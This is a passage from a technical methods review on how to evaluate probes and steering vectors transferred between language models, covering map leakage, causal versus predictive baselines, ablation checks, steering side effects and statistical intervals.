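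As another control, Lee and Kondor dropped every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. For toxicity, the words-only classifier's score fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while that of a probe transferred to a smaller Qwen model rose from 0.951 to 0.969. For jailbreaking, this left no positive examples, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish a probe from a word list.

A transferred tool also depends on the text used to fit the map. Sadeghi and Becker's map explained much less variance on questions and answers than on the neutral sentences it was fitted to. Bakker and Louizos's anchors serve the same role as those sentences. When a safety probe moved from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, to real conversations in another model, its AUROC was only 65.1, compared with 79.6 in the opposite direction. The conversations also lay further from the anchors than the target text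 did in the opposite direction.

Finally, one can hold out a concept, as the circuit experiments held out whole tasks. Lee and Kondor did this by leaving privacy violations out of a probe bank. A privacy probe transferred to Mistral had an AUROC of 0.677 with a map restricted to the bank's directions and 0.929 with an unrestricted map. They regard the second result as a risk, because a user would have needed labelled data to know that the probe could be trusted. The result is still encouraging as a test of the map, because the map preserved a property that nobody had selected it for.

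### When the map has seen the test texts

A map needs no labels, so fitting it on the probe's own dataset may seem harmless. Let the rows of $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the two models' activations on the same $n$ texts. If $n$ is no larger than the width of the target model and the rows of $H_B$ are linearly independent, regression without a penalty finds a $Q$ with $H_B Q = H_A$ exactly. The transferred probe's scores on those texts are then

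$$H_B Q w = H_A w,$$

which are the source probe's own scores. The AUROC equals the source model's whatever the target model represents, even if its weights are random. The three deception datasets together contain 1,390 dialogues, and the narrowest of the five models has a width of 2,048, so a map fitted on all of them could produce a perfect and meaningless transfer. A ridge penalty weakens the effect without removing it. Syed's misalignment maps, fitted and tested on the same 115 prompts, ran a similar risk.

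Using different texts from the same dataset removes this leak but leaves a subtler advantage, because the property varies more in those texts than in general text and the map covers it better. The second informal experiment compared the two kinds of map:

| Pair and task | Map fitted on general text | Map fitted on the task's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B, sentiment | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 1B to 3B, toxicity | 73.9% | 77.0% |
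| Gemma to Qwen, toxicity | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma to Qwen, sports news | 71.3% | 50.2% |

Fitting the map on the task's own texts improves transfer within Llama, by 14 points for sentiment, but worsens it from Gemma to Qwen, perhaps because a full map between these models has 3.5 million entries and overfits a small dataset. Fitting on these texts is legitimate if the claim is that a probe transfers given unlabelled examples of its subject, but it doesn't show that a general map can transfer the probe. Armstrong and colleagues made the narrower claim for refusal when they added 32 unlabelled instructions to their fitting data.

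A transfer test can also use the second model's labels indirectly, through its probes. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used a rotation to align truthfulness probes from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and the correlation between transferred and native scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. The rotation was fitted to the weights of both models' probes, so it depended on Mistral's labelled data. Even with those labels, the correlation stayed below the level within a model family.

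Using separate texts to fit the map, train the probe and test it would prevent all of these leaks. A target model with random weights is a good check that the separation worked, because a leaking map would give it a high score too. In Lee and Kondor's experiment, the random model scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on four of the five properties and 0.63 on the fifth, harmful content. The 0.63 may not come from a leak, since even a random network's activations depend on which words it reads, but it is the baseline for judging the transferred probe's score of 0.773.

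## How to report statistical and causal agreement separately

A transferred probe can score well on every kind of new input and still read a direction that the target model doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues found probes with this problem within single models by comparing them with directions trained to work under intervention. Their results imply that a transfer study needs two native tools as baselines, one for prediction and one for intervention.

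### Directions learned from interventions

The trained directions come from Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS runs the model on a base input, replaces part of its activation with the value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it should. To learn which part to replace, DAS rotates the activation, replaces one or more of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs as correct as possible.

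Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for the rotation with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers yes if their values add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is no. Replacing the first input with its value from (1, 1) should change the answer to yes. But replacing the first neuron's value with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60, gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays no and the swap fails to show that the network uses its first input. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, which changes the answer to yes.

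### A good probe that changes nothing

One of Emneby and colleagues' two test cases is a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. This model is a random process that moves among hidden states (here, three) and produces a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state but can compute the probability of each state. These three probabilities make up the belief state, and the best possible prediction of the next token depends only on them. The process is fully known, so one can compute the exact belief state after any sequence and the correct next-token probabilities for any belief state.

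In one test case, probes were fitted to predict the belief state from the transformer's activations. The activations were then shifted to move a probe's output to a different belief state, and the model's next-token probabilities were compared with those that the new belief state implies. The other test case is the birth-year experiment in Llama-2-7B, where one component of the activation was swapped between people born in different decades. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

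| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

As the ridge penalty grows, prediction error rises steadily, while intervention error falls and then rises. The ridge rows use the penalty with the lowest intervention error. In Llama, the probe is also closest to the DAS direction at that penalty. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 26° means that two very different procedures found much the same direction.

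Testing the probes on held-out data would have shown that the least-squares probe in Llama was overfitted. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the prompts, its error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed (0.27 and 0.28). But in the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, and steering with it still did nothing. Good prediction on new data therefore doesn't guarantee that steering with a probe will affect the model.

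They also considered whether the least-squares probe in Llama might combine many components that affect the output only together. They used DAS to search for a direction among the 100 components with the largest weights in the probe, which hold about a third of its squared weight, and found none that affected the output.

Both experiments involve predicting numbers, whereas most probes classify, so the same ridge penalty may not help a truthfulness probe. The ridge penalty was chosen, and DAS was trained, to reduce the reported intervention error, without separate test data, so both errors are probably a little too low.

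### A reference for each kind of agreement

Suppose someone transfers a birth-year probe into Llama-2-7B and uses the native least-squares probe as the reference. The least-squares probe's intervention error is 13.7, the same as the error without any intervention, so a transferred probe that does nothing would match it exactly. With DAS as the reference and no intervention as the floor, the recovery fraction is $(13.7 - 7.1)/(13.7 - 6.4) \approx 0.90$ for the native ridge probe and 0 for the least-squares probe.

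DAS would be an equally misleading reference for prediction. A linear readout from its direction explains only 31% of the variance in birth year, so a transferred probe that explained 40% would seem to beat the native tool. Statistical agreement should be measured against the native probe that predicts best on held-out data, and causal agreement against a native direction made for intervention.

Sadeghi and Becker show how much the choice can matter for transfer. They tested a series of directions running gradually from a probe to a mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference at equal side effects. When they used a probe-like direction as both the transferred tool and the native reference, three truthfulness transfers reached 1.6 to 2.7 times the native effect because the native directions were weak. Llama's own probe-like direction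 moved the margin between true and false answers by 0.07, while its mean difference moved it by 0.33.

A mean difference isn't always strong enough either, as Gemma-2 9B's failed French vector showed. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore includes a steering direction optimised directly for its effect, to distinguish a badly made direction from a behaviour that adding a vector can't control. In a transfer study, the optimised direction shows how much control was possible, but the native vector made by the same recipe is still the fair reference for the map, because the optimised direction, unlike the transferred one, was trained on the target.

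The causal reference also needs limits on its flexibility. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) replaced the rotation in this kind of search with nonlinear maps and found that complex enough maps scored nearly perfectly even in models that couldn't do the task. A linear DAS direction scored on new input pairs is a safer reference, and you can check it by running the same search on a model with random weights.

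### Adding a direction and removing it

An intervention can add a direction or remove it, and the two test different claims. If adding the direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, at least at that strength and on those prompts. If removing the direction abolishes the behaviour, the direction is necessary for it. The usual way to remove a direction $v$ of length 1 is to subtract the activation's component along it:

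$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Under a proposal posted on a forum in 2026, researchers would not rely on a safety probe until it had passed a necessity check. In the experiments behind the proposal, steering along directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed behaviour in proportion to the steering strength, but removing those directions often had no effect. In Gemma-2, removing the mean-difference direction for refusal raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing a version corrected for the largest source of variation within each class lowered them by 17 points. The check removes the direction at every token, computes a 95% interval for the change in behaviour, and raises an alarm if the interval includes zero.

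Removing the probe's direction is a useful check, but the model may still use the information even if its behaviour doesn't change. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, so that the activation is $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. A new probe can still recover $y$ perfectly, and the behaviour stays the same if later layers use the second copy.

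Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. When Jiang removed one probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the old one (0.988 against 0.987 in one model), and task accuracy barely fell. Jiang then kept removing directions until new probes approached chance or 100 directions had been removed. In four of the five architectures, this destroyed 78 to 97% of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 2%. The random control is essential because removing most of a layer can damage a model whichever directions are removed. On a task that counts open brackets, removing 100 of 128 dimensions at random destroyed 31 to 64% of the accuracy above chance.

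Removing a direction at a single layer can also fail because later layers restore it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model, and the number of responses showing the unwanted behaviour fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. In a repeat on the other half of the data, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction preserved the behaviour, even though it changed the wording of most responses.

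A direction can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, computed the mean difference in activations between questions about entities that a model knows and questions about ones it doesn't. They swapped the activation's component along this direction between matched questions and measured how often the model declined to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known entity the value from an unknown one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in refusal rate, while the opposite swap removed 7% of it. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%.

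These results show why researchers should state which test they used for a transfer claim. Llama's own direction hardly abolishes the behaviour, so if a direction transferred from Gemma also failed to abolish it, the map would not necessarily be at fault. Each test needs its own native score, and testing only the effect of adding a direction isn't enough to claim that the target model uses it.

The values in those swaps also came from real inputs, which matters because the strength of an intervention can change the result. Che and Li also steered with a published dictionary entry for unknown entities. At the published strength, this raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. Setting the entry near the top of its natural range at the entity's last token raised the share by only 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Strong steering may affect the behaviour through parts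 of the model that the entry never influences at its natural values. For a transferred vector, one can report how far steering moves the activation compared with its range on ordinary text.

Removal is also harder to transfer than addition. One has to measure how much of the direction is present, which is a probe's job, and then subtract that amount, which is a steering vector's job. With the map $P$ from source to target and the map $Q$, with offset $c$, in the opposite direction, a transferred removal is

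$$h' = h - \frac{(hQ + c)\cdot v}{vPQ \cdot v}\,vP.$$

The division ensures that the transferred probe outputs exactly zero after the removal. Projecting out $vP$ instead would use $vP$ itself to measure how much to remove, and directions carried forwards like this made very poor probes in Gemma. If $vPQ \cdot v$ is close to zero, the direction is lost when mapped to the second model and back, and the removal test isn't worth running.

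### Damage to other behaviour

A transferred vector contains the map's errors as well as the intended direction. These errors push the target model in irrelevant directions, so the transferred vector may do more damage than the native one for the same effect, and a success rate alone doesn't measure that damage.

The damage can be large even for native vectors. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers had an average coherence score of 49, while answers prompted for the same trait scored about 88. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) used eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma-2 models and found that damage generally grew with the intended effect. The ranking of steering methods depended on the measure, so comparing vectors on a single fluency score may favour the wrong one. The simplest comparison is to tune the transferred and native vectors to the same success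 rate, then report the fluency of both and their accuracy on a few unrelated tasks.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) suggests a more thorough comparison. It finds how strongly one can steer each behaviour before the text degrades, then measures how fast 67 behaviours change as steering strength increases. Doing this for both the native and the transferred vector would give two lists of 67 slopes. If the lists agreed closely, that would be much stronger evidence of causal agreement than similar success on one behaviour, because two vectors can both produce refusals while only one also makes the model rude.

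Averages over prompts can also hide damage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a vector with a positive average effect often has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. The share of prompts where the effect is reversed is easy to compute from results the researcher already has.

### A constructed example

This table uses invented numbers to show what a report could look like. In the example, a researcher has transferred a probe and a steering vector for the same property. The floor is the average score over many random maps.

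| Test | Native | Transferred | Random map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on familiar inputs (AUROC) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Detection on new inputs (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Steering success | 80% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 |

The results on familiar inputs support the claim that the transferred probe detects the property in the target model on similar text, with 89% of the native probe's advantage over random maps. They don't support using the probe to monitor other text, and they provide no evidence that the target model uses the direction.

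On new inputs, the native probe still works fairly well, so the target model represents the property there in a form a linear probe can use. The transferred probe has lost most of its advantage. The researcher can say that transfer to new inputs was poor, but can't attribute this to the map without also testing the original probe on new inputs in the source model.

The steering result supports the claim that adding the transferred vector produces the behaviour on half of the prompts. It also supports the claim that this effect depends on the map, provided the random maps' vectors had the same length or side effects. It doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the direction, since nobody tested removing that direction. The table should include a row for removal marked "not tested", so that readers don't assume steering covered it.

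Averaging the three fractions would give 0.59, which describes none of the results. The detector is good for familiar text but not for monitoring a model in use.

### An interval for the recovery fraction

The recovery fraction depends on three measured scores, so it has more uncertainty than any of them. The easiest way to estimate that uncertainty is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original test items, with replacement.
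2. Score the native tool, the transferred tool and the random maps on these same items, also drawing the random maps with replacement.
3. Compute the recovery fraction.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the fractions.

Items that belong together have to stay together. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, resample each question along with all its answers.

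Drawing the same items for all three scores matters because the scores tend to rise and fall together. An easy test set helps both the native and the transferred tool, and much of that effect cancels in the fraction. For large samples, the variance of the fraction $R = (T - F)/(N - F)$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(T - RN - (1 - R)F\big)}{(N - F)^2}.$$

A positive correlation between $T$ and $N$ makes the numerator smaller.

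Suppose each row of the constructed example comes from 200 test items, half of them positive in the two detection tests. Ignoring the correlations and the uncertainty of the floor, the intervals are roughly

| Test | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on familiar inputs | 0.89 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Detection on new inputs | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.60 |
| Steering success | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

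On new inputs, the transferred probe may be no better than a random map, or it may keep more than half of the native advantage. The point estimate of 0.28 does not show this range. Including the correlations would narrow some intervals. For example, if the native vector succeeded on every prompt where the transferred one did, the steering interval would be 0.52 to 0.68.

If the native score is at or below the floor in more than a few of the resampled test sets, the fraction has no useful interval, and the report should give only the raw scores. The bootstrap also assumes that the size of the test set was fixed in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts until the interval looks good needs a method designed for checking the data repeatedly, such as those that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies to causal claims in interpretability.

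### Showing that a transferred tool is no worse

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a transferred tool works as well as a native one. On familiar inputs, the constructed probes differ by 0.04 in AUROC. With 200 items and the same simplifications, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.02 to 0.10. The difference isn't significant, but the transferred probe could be worse by as much as 0.10. A smaller test set would have made the difference even less significant without providing any more evidence that the probes are equal.

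A non-inferiority test is appropriate here. It uses a margin $m$, the largest loss that would be acceptable in use, chosen before seeing the results. The transferred tool passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for $N - T$ is below $m$. In the example, this upper end is about 0.09, so the probe fails with a margin of either 0.05 or 0.08. If the observed difference stayed at 0.04, passing would take about 350 items with a margin of 0.08 and about 5,500 with a margin of 0.05. When both probes score the same items, the correlation between them would reduce the number of items needed, possibly by a lot.

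The margin must be much smaller than $N - F$, the distance between the native score and the floor. When circuits were transferred from Llama 1B to 3B, the native circuit for indirect object identification scored 0.28 and an untrained map scored 0.25. With a margin of 0.05, the untrained map would count as no worse than the native circuit. One way to avoid this is to set the margin as a share of $N - F$. This is equivalent to requiring the whole interval for the recovery fraction to lie above some value.

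Sadeghi and Becker set their thresholds before running their experiments. For probing and steering separately, they counted a fraction of at least 0.8 as strong sharing between models and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. Nine of their twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. This result is less satisfying than saying that probes transferred better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it describes the gap between the two kinds of transfer more accurately. However, they classified the pairs by their point estimates, so a pair just above 0.8 could count as strong sharing even if its interval extended well below 0.8.

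### The cost of a native tool

Requiring a native tool seems to defeat the purpose of transfer. If a researcher has to train a sparse autoencoder on the target model to evaluate a transferred one, they may as well use the native one.

Some claims don't need a native tool. No tool can score above the maximum of its scale, so replacing $N$ with that maximum gives a lower bound on the recovery fraction:

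$$R \ge \frac{T - F}{N_{\max} - F}.$$

For the constructed probe on familiar inputs this is $(0.88 - 0.55)/(1 - 0.55) \approx 0.73$, which is already a good result. For steering it is 0.47, and for new inputs only 0.16. A high score and a low floor can therefore be enough to show that a transferred tool works, even without a native reference. A low score is ambiguous, because the map may have failed or the property may be hard to detect or control in that model.

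When the bound is too low to be useful, researchers can build native tools for a sample of cases. A researcher who wants to transfer thousands of labelled dictionary entries could choose 30 at random, collect examples of each concept, build native probes and steering vectors, and report the spread of recovery fractions. The sample has to be random because if the researcher picks concepts that seem likely to work, the result applies only to concepts of that sort.

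Even if all $n$ sampled concepts transfer, many others may fail. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate among the rest is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 26% for 10 concepts and about 10% for 30. Success with one concept is also weak evidence that another will transfer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes this criticism of steering methods in general. Among the language vectors in Gemma, for example, German transferred almost perfectly and Greek hardly at all. Measurements that take little compute can help identify risky cases. For instance, one could calculate Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score for every concept and avoid extrapolating to those with lower coverage than any in the sample.

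Extrapolating to new models is harder because studies test so few of them. Three models give six ordered pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so a peculiarity of Gemma can affect most of the results. A study of Llama, Qwen and Gemma should state that it tested three models, and that any recovery fraction it predicts for a fourth family is a guess until someone builds at least one native tool for that family.
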